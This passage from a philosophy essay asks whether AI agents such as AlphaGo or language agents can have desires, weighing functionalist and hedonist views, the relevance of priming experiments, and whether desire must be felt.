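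A functionalist can say that AlphaGo does want to win, in a thin sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini try to identify a richer sense using Heathwood's idea of genuine attraction. They suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when its disposition to perform it comes from reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals, and not from habit or some abnormal process. But Quinn's man who turns on radios could use excellent reasoning to plan an efficient route past every radio in town and still see nothing good about the radios being on.

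### The case without priming experiments

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument would be no weaker if further replications showed the priming experiments to be worthless, because it relies on theories of desire and on what language agents do. Butlin's account of agency wouldn't change either. A hedonist would still deny that an unfeeling system has active desires even if every priming experiment had replicated.

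The experiments matter mainly to someone who has no settled theory of desire but thinks active desires must be felt because every clear example she knows of is felt. A solid case of an active but unfelt human desire would remove this reason, but one is hard to find outside the priming experiments. When Ruth is asleep, her hopes for her daughter are inactive, and the people who squeezed harder for hidden coins knew they were trying to win money.

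The fact that every clear example of desire involves a creature that can feel is not very strong evidence that AI can't have desires. Every clear example also involves a living animal with a brain, and most people wouldn't conclude from this alone that nothing else could ever want anything. It might be more informative to test whether an AI agent keeps the same goal when someone rewords its instructions, changes the reward or blocks its usual method. If it doesn't, there may be no desire to argue about, and if it does, we still have to decide whether desire requires feeling.
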